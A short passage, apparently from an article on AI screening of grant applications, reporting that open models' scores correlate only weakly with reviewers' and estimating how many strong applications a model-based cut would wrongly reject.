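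Yusuf's results show how risky such a large cut can be. Scores from the best of six freely downloadable models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the half that the model scored lowest would eliminate about 42% of the applications that reviewers would put in the top half, compared with 50% for a lottery. CRANE's system may have been better, but a funder would need to test it against reviewers' scores before using it to reject applications unread.
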